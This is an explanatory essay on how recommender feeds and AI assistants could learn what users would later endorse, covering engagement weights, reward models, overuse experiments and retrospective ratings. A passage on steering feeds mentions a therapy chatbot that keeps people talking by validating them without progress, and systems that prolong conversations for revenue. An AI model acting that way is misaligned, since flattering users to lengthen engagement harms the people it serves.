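# Learning what users would endorse from later ratings, behaviour and interviews

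## What a user would endorse, and the signals that bear on it

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos, songs or articles to show a person, and AI assistants choose what to write in reply to a request. Both need an estimate of what the person wants, which developers mostly build from things that are easy to record, such as clicks, minutes watched, or a thumbs-up under an answer. Developers could instead model what people would later be glad to have chosen.

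A hypothetical user opens a short-video app at nine in the evening to find a recipe and puts the phone down at half past ten. The app's log lists 110 videos, most of which she skipped within seconds. Her longest stretch was on clips of strangers arguing in car parks, which she watched to the end, one after another. Three days later, she tells a researcher that she cooked the recipe and was pleased with it, that she told a friend about a clip on how locks work, and that the car-park arguments were a waste of forty minutes. When an interviewer then asks what she wants from the app in general, she says she wants ideas for cooking and wants to be in bed by ten. Neither the log nor her ratings showed that she wanted to be in bed by then.

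None of these records is enough on its own to show what she would endorse. The log accurately records what held her attention. She may rate the car-park clips a little too low because she is embarrassed by them, and people in interviews tend to describe the person they would like to be.

### Endorsement and its neighbours

Here, a user endorses something if she judges that it was worth choosing, once she has had time to think and knows how it turned out. A user who watches a recipe clip one evening can't yet know whether the recipe will work, however long she thinks about it. A rating she gives three days later is only evidence of endorsement, since she may have forgotten the clip or answered in a hurry.

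Asking people what they want is therefore not quite enough. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) separates stated preferences, which people express when asked, from reflective preferences, which they form by thinking over their goals, their values and how they want a feed to shape their time. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes a related argument about second-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. Two people may click on the same celebrity gossip headline, one contentedly and the other wishing she were not the sort of person who does. Because their clicks look identical, *Recommended Selves* concludes that a recommender could hardly avoid asking people outright. That may be slightly too strong, since a person who installs an app blocker shows a second-order preference by acting, but it seems right for clicks and watch time.

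Momentary liking is easy to confuse with endorsement. The user laughed at some of the car-park clips and would have given them a thumbs-up on the spot. That thumbs-up would have been an immediate rating, a judgement given during or right after an interaction. Such a rating can be sincere even if the user no longer agrees with it by Thursday.

Engagement is even less closely tied to what a user would endorse. It covers any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or continuing to watch, whatever the motive. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X, formerly Twitter, in which researchers surveyed 715 users on 19 basic values and scored the posts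 in each person's feeds against the answers. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. This is good evidence that engagement diverges from stated values, but weaker evidence about endorsement, because a person can be glad to have read something she disagrees with.

Well-being is broader than endorsement because it covers how well someone's life is going overall. A reader can endorse having read a long report on a famine even though it left her miserable for the evening. Well-being also depends on sleep, money, health and friends, so a single feed changes it only slightly and a single video hardly at all. Endorsement isn't a moral standard either, since people can stand by choices that are bad for everyone else.

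### How a feed ranks and how an assistant learns

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual procedure from company posts, papers and leaked documents. After automated moderation has removed forbidden material, a fast, rough algorithm cuts the remaining millions of items to a few hundred candidates, typically about 500. A slower model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a number, its ranking weight, and adds up the results:

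score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

It sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order a little (for example, to avoid ten posts in a row by one author) and shows the top of the list.

X is the best-documented case. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced its 2025 code and found about 1,700 candidates per request and 15 predicted kinds of engagement, but no production weights. X's May description (2026) lists predictions for likes, replies, reposts and "dwell" (pausing on a post), and negatively weighted predictions for blocking, muting and reporting. Dwell may not show what users would endorse. Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave it out, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* considered this a strength, because ranking by dwell promotes posts that people cannot help staring at but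 would never share.

X then released its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian technology site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Suppose, with invented probabilities and no other terms, that our user has a 20% chance of liking the clip about locks and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The clip's score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125. A political jibe has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, so its score is 0.025 + 0.2 − 0.047, or about 0.178. The jibe ranks higher, even though she is four times as likely to like the clip about locks.

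The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not totals of what others have done, so the ratio of 234 to 0.5 does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any noticeable effect.

Employees set the weights mostly from experiments, surveys and their own judgement, not from a theory of what users value, and they keep changing them. Mick, who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. Sometimes employees have to change a weight because the interface has changed. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a bigger like button, which more people press, so each like is weaker evidence that someone valued the item.

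Assistants learn from human judgement by another route. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers have it write two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices they fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

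so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant, over many rounds of trial and error, towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. They can feed in users' thumbs-up in much the same way.

Raters normally judge an answer within minutes, before anyone has acted on it. A rater can see whether a letter to a landlord is clear and polite, but only the user will find out, some weeks later, whether it got the deposit back, and by then nobody asks them. Developers can avoid this problem where a machine can check the result, as with much computer code, but most advice can't be checked that way.

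Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what one cares about) to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. For example, watch time might be a fair guide to which of last month's videos people valued, but a poor one after the platform and video makers have spent a year trying to raise it.

### Forethought's sketch of a preference model

The research organisation Forethought set out a different target in January 2026. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the organisation labels a rough research note, describes five tools to help people make decisions they would endorse, among them an "aligned recommender system". Its feed should still be engaging in the moment, but users should also be happy weeks later about what they viewed. At the centre is a preference model, a learned function that predicts how much a given user would endorse a given item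 or action. Forethought would build it from five inputs:

- how nourishing or worthwhile an item seemed to the user when she rated it a few days later
- what she is naturally drawn to
- which items led her down a rabbit hole (a chain of items that carries a user beyond what she set out to do) into others she found worthwhile, and which led to things that felt empty
- when she endorsed doing something else, such as chores, work, a nap or a walk, and how best to prompt her to do it
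- occasional longer interviews, which should still be fun, to draw out more reflective views and calibrate the rest

The fourth input departs most from current practice. In the weighted sum above, every candidate is something to look at, and no term represents going to bed. A model that scores actions as well as items can at least compare the next video with closing the app. The second input seems to be included for the opposite reason. Users would not open a feed that contained only worthy material, and what attracts a user is information about her even when it shouldn't determine what she sees.

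Forethought gives two reasons for mixing the inputs. They "balance each other out to guard against naive optimization", and a mixture would help a system learn to translate between data that is easy to get and data that is sparser but more robust. These aims conflict somewhat. The inputs balance each other when they go wrong in different ways, so that a video that exploits one does badly on another. But translating between them requires that they agree closely enough for watch time, say, to predict a rating. A model that has learned to predict ratings mostly from watch time will also inherit many of watch time's faults.

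Forethought itself raises the concern that people might struggle to understand what they want from the content they consume, or to judge accurately in hindsight which pieces were useful to them. If our user cannot tell on Thursday whether Monday's clip about locks did her any good, collecting more Thursday ratings will not help much, because the model will learn what she believes is good for her rather than what is.

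The other doubt is that a good system needs plenty of data about users' long-term preferences, but collecting that data may require a good system that people already want to use. Forethought suggests making collection as painless as possible, using occasional in-depth reviews to anchor predictions from more readily available data, and starting with people who want the product badly enough to put up with clumsy questions. Recruiting these people first would probably get a project started, but it would also fill the first data set with people unusually unhappy with their feeds, and what they endorse may be a poor guide to what other users would endorse.

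### What platforms already measure

Large platforms have much of this data in some form. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented, and sorts what platforms measure into six types.

Retention is whether and how often a user comes back, measured for example by daily or monthly active users. Engagement is an action on an item, as above. A quality metric is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as how informative or toxic it is, and it may come from paid raters, a classifier or a simple rule. An item-level survey asks a user about one particular item ("is this item worth your time?"), while a user-level survey asks about their overall experience or attitudes. A user control is a setting, such as "follow", "see less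 like this" or "block", that changes what the user sees afterwards. MySky, a recent feed for the social network Bluesky, gives users much more control. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe it as a feed that users can inspect and change.

A like counts as engagement rather than as a control, because other people can see it and it does not directly change the feed. A platform can also pursue several of these signals at once on different timescales, so it can be true both that it maximises engagement and that it maximises retention. For example, it may rank posts by predicted clicks, decide whether to launch a new feature on one or two weeks of experimental results, and judge the team responsible by the number of daily users over six to twelve months.

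Forethought's inputs only partly fit this scheme. Natural draw is a form of engagement, and a rating after a few days is a delayed item-level survey. The scheme has no type for rabbit holes, which are chains of items, because each of its types concerns either a single item or the user as a whole. It also has no type for long interviews.

| Source | Cost to the user | Quantity | Delay | Typical error |
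|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | None | Every item shown | Seconds | Mixes up value with impulse, habit and anger |
| Immediate rating | A tap | A small share of items | Seconds to minutes | Ignores consequences; depends on wording |
| Retrospective rating | Effort to recall | A few items per user | Hours to weeks | Faulty memory, second thoughts about image |
| Chains of items | None to log, some to rate | Every session | Minutes to hours | Length alone cannot separate absorbing from empty |
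| User control | Finding and using it | A few percent of users | Whenever the user acts | Unrepresentative users; strategic use |
| Reflective interview | Several minutes of thought | Very few per user | Weeks or months apart | Ideals in place of wants; leading questions |
| Retention | None | One series per user | Weeks to months | Hard to trace to any item; habit counts as approval |

The error in the engagement row is systematic, so collecting more of the same data does not correct it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals, especially when there are very many of them, over-represent fast emotional reactions, so a system that learns from them learns the reactive side of its users. Surveys collect fewer responses but are more representative in one respect, because platforms usually choose the users and items at random,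 whereas a minority of very active people produces most of the clicks and blocks. However, people rate generously, and participants in the workshop said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

The scarcity of survey answers would matter less if more plentiful signals predicted them well. One platform at the workshop reported that its models of item-level surveys typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some do better. A correlation of 0.2 explains about 4% of the variation in answers. Even a weak predictor can improve a feed on average, because a ranker makes thousands of small choices and slight gains add up, but it is too weak to justify telling a particular user that a session wasted her time.

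## What behaviour shows about what users want

Ranking by clicks and minutes watched rests on the revealed-preference assumption that what people choose shows what they want. An economist who sees a shopper pay more for pears than for apples concludes that she values pears more. By the same reasoning, if our user watched the car-park arguments to the end, she preferred them to everything else she could have been doing.

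Behaviour is useful evidence of what users want because it is plentiful, easy to collect and free of flattering self-description. Someone who tells an interviewer that she wants documentaries may never open one, and a system that relied on her answer would serve her badly.

People also use feeds less when platforms stop ranking posts by predicted behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The normal feeds in these comparisons also took quality into account, so the differences can't all be credited to predicted engagement. Time spent is also itself a behaviour, so a fall in it shows that users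 lost something only if one already accepts revealed preference.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes better evidence from a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues. They estimated that personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus (the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it) than a list with bestsellers first, though some people gained much more than others.

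### Two decision-makers in one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. They introduce the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying about this.

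In the model a user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and two parts of her mind share control. One part looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The other reacts to the item in front of her, and when an item appeals to it she goes on to the next before the first part has had a say. Kleinberg and colleagues count the forward-looking part's preferences as her real ones. Four numbers describe her situation:

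- v, the average value of an item to her while she still wants something from the session
- W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, which she gives up with each item
- q, the span, which is the chance after each item that she still wants more
- p, the moreishness, which is the chance that an item pulls her on to the next one whether or not she wants it

The session has two phases. While she still wants items, she gains v − W from each, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which gives her nothing and costs her W. So

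expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first line comes out negative, she foresees a bad evening and doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Take W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and let the platform try out content that differs only in moreishness.

| Moreishness p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
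| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

In the middle column, the platform's results improve with each row until the user quits. If the platform stopped just before that, her visits would be worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting values when only moreishness changes. As long as a visit is worth anything to the user, a little more moreishness lengthens it without driving her away, so sessions are always longest just below the level of moreishness that makes her quit. Her abrupt exit resembles a familiar pattern on real platforms, where people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

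Session length alone can't show whether a change helps or harms the user, because better content lengthens sessions too. Suppose the platform leaves p at zero and instead finds material that holds her considered interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.93. Her sessions again grow from 5 items to 14, but her utility rises from 10 to 28. An experiment that measured only session length could not distinguish this change from the move to p = 0.9, which removes nine-tenths of her utility. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on her behalf would have the same problem if it had only her activity as evidence.

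Real platforms record far more than session length, but the paper leaves out most of this data for simplicity. It proves that session length, the most obvious behavioural record, can't separate the two cases, but it doesn't rule out that other records could.

The model also does not imply that a platform should drive moreishness to zero, since what grips people is often also what they enjoy. Suppose that each item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 3 + p, with W and q as before. Her utility then peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and sessions last just over 6 items, compared with 10 for content with no pull. A platform maximising session length would raise p to 0.94, where sessions last nearly 20 items and her utility is again zero.

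The same formulas show what a break reminder might do. In the model, a feed that mixes several kinds of content behaves like their weighted average. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item that has little value, has little pull and is unlikely to satisfy whatever the user came for. If one item in ten is a reminder with v = 0, p = 0 and q close to 1, a feed that started at p = 0.9 now has p = 0.81, v = 2.7 and q = 0.82. Sessions shorten from 14 items to about 10, and the user's utility rises from 1 to about 5. In a feed with no moreishness, the same reminders would only be a nuisance.

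### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the longest sessions are not the best ones, the content behind them must either be more moreish or have a longer span and lower value. The second case involves no lapse of self-control. A user who wants to mend a tap may willingly and attentively watch ten instructional videos when one good video would have done. With p = 0 and W = 1, content with value v = 3 and span q = 0.8 gives her a utility of 10 in 5 items, while content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 gives her 5 in 10 items. A platform that chooses content by session length picks the second.

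It follows that engagement is a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is worth about the same. Say that moreishness never exceeds a, that average value always lies within b of some figure v₀, and that T is the expected length of the session that would be best for the user. Then a platform that maximises session length costs her at most

2b × T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

compared with the best it could have done. With a and b both at 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.3 out of a possible 10. With a at 0.9 the bound is nearly 29, which guarantees nothing. A library of recorded lectures probably comes near the first case, and it would be surprising if a feed of short videos did. Platforms can't observe p directly, though they could use occasional surveys to find out which kind of content they have.

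Engagement can also mislead when a platform never tries the alternatives. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who are never tempted and always pick the best option shown. In each round the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are moderately good for everyone, while niche items delight a small minority and mildly disappoint the rest. If the minority is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never learns which users would have loved them.

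Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind, then stops showing niche items to users whose choices suggest they don't care for them. When the platform discounts each future round by a tenth, the exploring policy lowers engagement by 1.2% and raises utility by 51%. The model fixes the average value of niche items at zero, so the rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each of them must gain, and nearly all of the 51% goes to a handful of people with enormous benefits. The small loss of engagement seems more robust than the utility gain, since a popular item is always on the screen.

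### How much use is overuse

How much this matters depends on how often people do more than they would have chosen. The best-known measurement is from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

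A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of revealed preference, because people who always do what they want have no reason to pay for limits on their own phone use.

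In a separate random draw, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

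Their headline estimate, that self-control problems account for 31% of use, combines the two results. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day. But using less this week also weakens next week's habit, and when the economists modelled this effect over time, the reduction settled at 48 minutes a day, or 31%. Unlike the measured 22 minutes, the 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

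The average also hides large differences between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had no wish to change how much they used their phones. A platform that discounted everyone's watch time by a third would misjudge most of its users, and it still wouldn't know which minutes to discount.

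Users can overuse an app this much and still get a lot out of it. In the worked example above, a session that is 31% unwanted corresponds to p of about 0.69 and a utility of 7.75, so the user keeps more than three-quarters of the utility she could have had. The economists' dollar figures suggest something similar. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of yearly consumer surplus for individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

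Participants who received neither treatment used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. The error is only about 4%, but participants underestimated their use in every survey. This is evidence against the Kleinberg model, in which the user foresees how long she will stay. A user who underestimates this can keep opening the app after it has stopped being worth her time, so a platform can't rely on her quitting as a warning that this has happened.

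The sample was not representative of American adults, although reweighting it to match them raised the estimate. The surveys also walked people through setting limits, which presumably had more effect than a feature buried in a menu would have. The experiment predates the spread of short video, and the 2026 brief adds no new measurement of the 31%. In the newer experiment it cites, people gave up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks, which improved an index of their well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. That effect is small, and it doesn't show how much of their use they would have endorsed.

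*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a higher figure, based on a different measure. Reinecke and Hofmann found that more than half of social media sessions conflict with some other important goal. But conflict is a weak test of whether people would endorse a session, because they can knowingly put off the washing-up and be glad they did. Session-by-session studies of regret come closer to measuring endorsement.

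Setting a time limit or installing an app blocker is also behaviour. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes such tools as a way for people to hand their goals to software because they don't trust their future selves to stick to them. If our user sets a 30-minute limit on Monday for Tuesday, then tries to get past it on Tuesday, both actions reveal preferences. The limit is the better guide to what she would endorse because she set it when no clip was playing, though she didn't know what Tuesday's videos would be like.

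Allcott and colleagues use the same idea to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test autoplay this way by letting people decide each evening whether to have it on the next day. The answers would come mainly from people who know they have a problem, and would depend on how hard the choice is to override. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could override a limit at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. A short wait may be enough if temptation passes quickly. *SwitchTube* reports that prior work generally finds stricter tools cut screen time more. But a strict limit can also lock someone out when she has a good reason to continue.

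People with perfect self-control may still use a platform they wish did not exist. The 2026 brief describes work by Bursztyn and colleagues on users who stay on such a platform because everyone they know is there. Each is right to stay as long as the others do. Their visits only show what they want given that the platform exists, and neither a time limit nor a better ranking can change that.

### What return visits add

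Users' behaviour over several months may be easier to interpret than their behaviour in one session. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, mostly by dropping the penalties for clickbait and for sites built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube made the opposite kind of change, demoting videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

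Cunningham and colleagues take both cases from published accounts of the companies' internal work, and do not say how large Facebook's two-year difference was. Still, a company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have been wrong even about its own traffic. It is less certain that users were better off, because people can return out of habit.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a statistical way of tracing return visits to what users saw in earlier sessions. The researchers, who worked at Meta, start from the idea that a gripping but empty session brings people back soon or not at all, whereas a useful one keeps bringing them back for a long time. They express this as a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at which a user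 opens the app at a given moment is

rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

μ is the base rate of visits not triggered by earlier ones, and s is the time since a past session. That session triggers on average α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what she saw in it. The β terms set how fast each effect fades, and in the model the impulsive effect must fade faster. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day, after one day the impulsive effect is down to about 2% of its initial strength and the useful effect to 37%.

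Their main theorem is that the two parts are identifiable. No two different sets of values produce the same pattern of visits, so with enough data a standard statistical fit will find the true ones. A platform could then rank items by the useful part alone. The proof assumes that the two rates of fading differ, that the user has seen a sufficiently varied range of content, and that what the platform shows her doesn't depend on when she has visited before. The last condition looks hard to meet, since most recommenders adjust to each visit as it happens.

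Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, which they generated from the model itself. It recovered the hidden values well, and ranking by the estimated useful part achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement achieved little more than half that utility once the user's impulses and interests differed even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could no longer distinguish them. These results show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes, but nobody has yet checked on a real platform whether they do.

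The method also needs a great deal of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help, but the estimates would then describe a type of user rather than any one person.

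The larger doubt is about habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, where someone's visits may have little to do with how good the last ones were. Yet in the 2020 experiment, the effect of three weeks' reduced use was still visible up to six weeks later. That experiment measured minutes rather than visits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that past use can raise later use for weeks for reasons other than usefulness. The model would count such a habit as value because it treats every slowly fading effect that way. Even if the model is right, a platform that maximised only the number of daily users could do so by reinforcing the fast-fading impulse, so that people never stayed away long enough for it to fade.

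### Users who steer, and the pull of everything else

So far the user has only reacted to what the platform shows her, but many people know that a feed learns from them and act accordingly. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for such a user to get the feed she wants. In the main case, some items are tempting and hold her longer, while others are more rewarding to her. She can decide calmly whether to open an item, but once she has opened it, how long she stays depends on impulse. An algorithm that maximises engagement will keep offering the tempting items as long as she opens them.

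To change this she has to refuse tempting items for a while, giving up whatever she would have got from them. When the algorithm's first guess about her leans heavily towards the tempting kind, because so many other users like it, refusing pays only if she looks ahead further than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions, where r(b) is the reward from the kind she prefers and r(a) the reward from the tempting kind. If these are 10 and 8, she has to think at least 5 interactions ahead. If they are 10 and 9, it is 10. A user who looks less far ahead takes the tempting item every time, and her record then looks exactly like that of someone who prefers it.

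A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose the tempting kind of item holds a user twice as long as the other kind, the rewards are 10 and 8, and pressing the button takes away 0.5 on the same scale. The foresight she needs then drops from 5 interactions to 3.25, because she can show what she wants without refusing every tempting item. The annoyance is part of why the button works, since people have little reason to press it unless they mean it.

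Steering also makes skips ambiguous. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. If she skips the singer at work to keep the next hour quiet, a system that treats the skip as dislike will wrongly leave the singer out of her evening music. The theory extends to chatbots. An engineer may want a quick answer from a system that earns more from long conversations, and a therapy chatbot can keep people talking by validating them while they make little progress. The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm can predict how they will behave. These are strong assumptions, so the exact thresholds matter less than the general pattern.

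Platforms that try to avoid these problems by recommending only what is good for people tend to fail, and Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia", and returned it unwatched four months later, finally seeing the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

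In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and always has at least one option outside the platform. The table applies this to their examples with invented values, weighting enrichment at one quarter and temptation at three quarters, roughly as for the typical user in their simulations.

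| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video explaining language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the user would otherwise be gambling, the explanatory video is a poor recommendation, because she ignores it, gambles and gets nothing. *MythBusters* is better, because she watches it and gets 5. If she would otherwise be revising, *MythBusters* does harm, because it draws her away from something worth 9. The explanatory video is then the better choice, because it doesn't tempt her and she goes back to revising. Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knows all these values and how likely each outside option is, its best policy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, including what she gets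 if she turns it down. Showing her more items can make her worse off, which can't happen when people simply choose what is best for them.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy beat the four alternatives in every reported setting. Where outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those options. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but that data contains no clicks, so the researchers simulated both the clicks and the viewing. They consider the model better suited to YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to play, than to feeds such as X, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it.

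Anwar and colleagues' policy needs more than behavioural data. To separate enrichment from temptation, they combine people's choices and ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. The platform also needs an estimate of how worthwhile people's outside options are on average, which the researchers suggest getting from a short survey.

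## Ratings given after the fact

Anwar and colleagues' assumption about ratings is more likely to hold if some time passes between the choice and the rating. A retrospective rating is one that a user gives hours to weeks after seeing an item, when its immediate appeal has worn off and she may know what came of it. On Monday night our user could say only that the recipe looked good, but by Thursday she had cooked it and could judge the result.

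### Choosing the items, the delay and the question

Her session contained 110 videos and she will put up with perhaps three questions, so the platform has to decide which videos to ask about. It could pick random moments in the session and ask about whatever was on the screen, so that each answer stands for the same amount of her time. The car-park arguments took up 40 of her 90 minutes, so over many such sessions about 44% of the questions would concern them. If every video had the same chance of being picked instead, most questions would concern clips she skipped within seconds. Asking only about clips she liked or shared would miss the ones she watched without pressing anything.

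How long to wait depends on the item. A user can judge a joke within a minute, but needs a few days for a recipe and may need several weeks for a letter to a landlord. Forethought suggests waiting a few days for feeds. A platform could choose the delay by experiment, asking some users after a day, others after a week and others after a month, and checking when the average answer for each kind of item stops changing. It should ask different people at each delay, because someone who has already rated an item may simply repeat her earlier answer.

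Some platforms already use a rough version of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies survey users about their last session when they reopen the app. These surveys are cheap to run and reach users before anything new has caught their attention. However, the delay depends on when each user returns, which might be after ten minutes or a month, and people who have left for good never see the question.

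By Thursday she will have forgotten most of the clips, so she needs a reminder. Replaying a clip would bring back some of the temptation. It is probably safer to show her a still image, a plain description ("two men argue over a parking space") and how long she watched. The viewing time is useful because people tend to ignore duration when they look back. Seeing it might also embarrass her into a harsher rating, which a platform could test by hiding the time from half of its users.

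The question "Are you glad you watched this?" comes closer to measuring endorsement than "Did you like it?", which requires users to recall a mood. Users should also be able to answer that they don't remember. A platform shouldn't count that answer as a low rating, since people forget many jokes they enjoyed.

When users rate an assistant's advice, it helps to ask them what happened before asking for the rating. Luck can still affect their answers. A user might rate a poor letter to a landlord highly because the landlord would have returned the deposit anyway, or rate a good letter badly because the landlord was stubborn. This mostly averages out over thousands of users, but it makes any one person's rating less reliable.

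Waiting also leaves a platform with much less data. If it asks each user three questions a week and gets an answer to one in twenty, it collects about eight answers per user per year, so it has to predict nearly all ratings from other data. By the time a user rates a clip, the clip may have dropped out of circulation and engineers may have replaced the ranking model that chose it. The system can still learn about similar clips from the rating, but this will help least with news, where next week's items may have little in common with last week's.

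### What people remember

A later rating also depends on memory, and people don't remember an experience as the sum of how it felt at each moment. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in which participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds.

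Psychologists explain this by the peak–end rule, which says that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moments. A 1993 experiment, described in *From Experience to Memory*, tested the rule with short, plotless film clips. Participants moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt while watching, then rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of the slider's most extreme position and its final position predicted these ratings best. How long an experience lasted has little influence on how people judge it, which psychologists call duration neglect. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* cites evidence of duration neglect from studies of pain and unpleasant noise.

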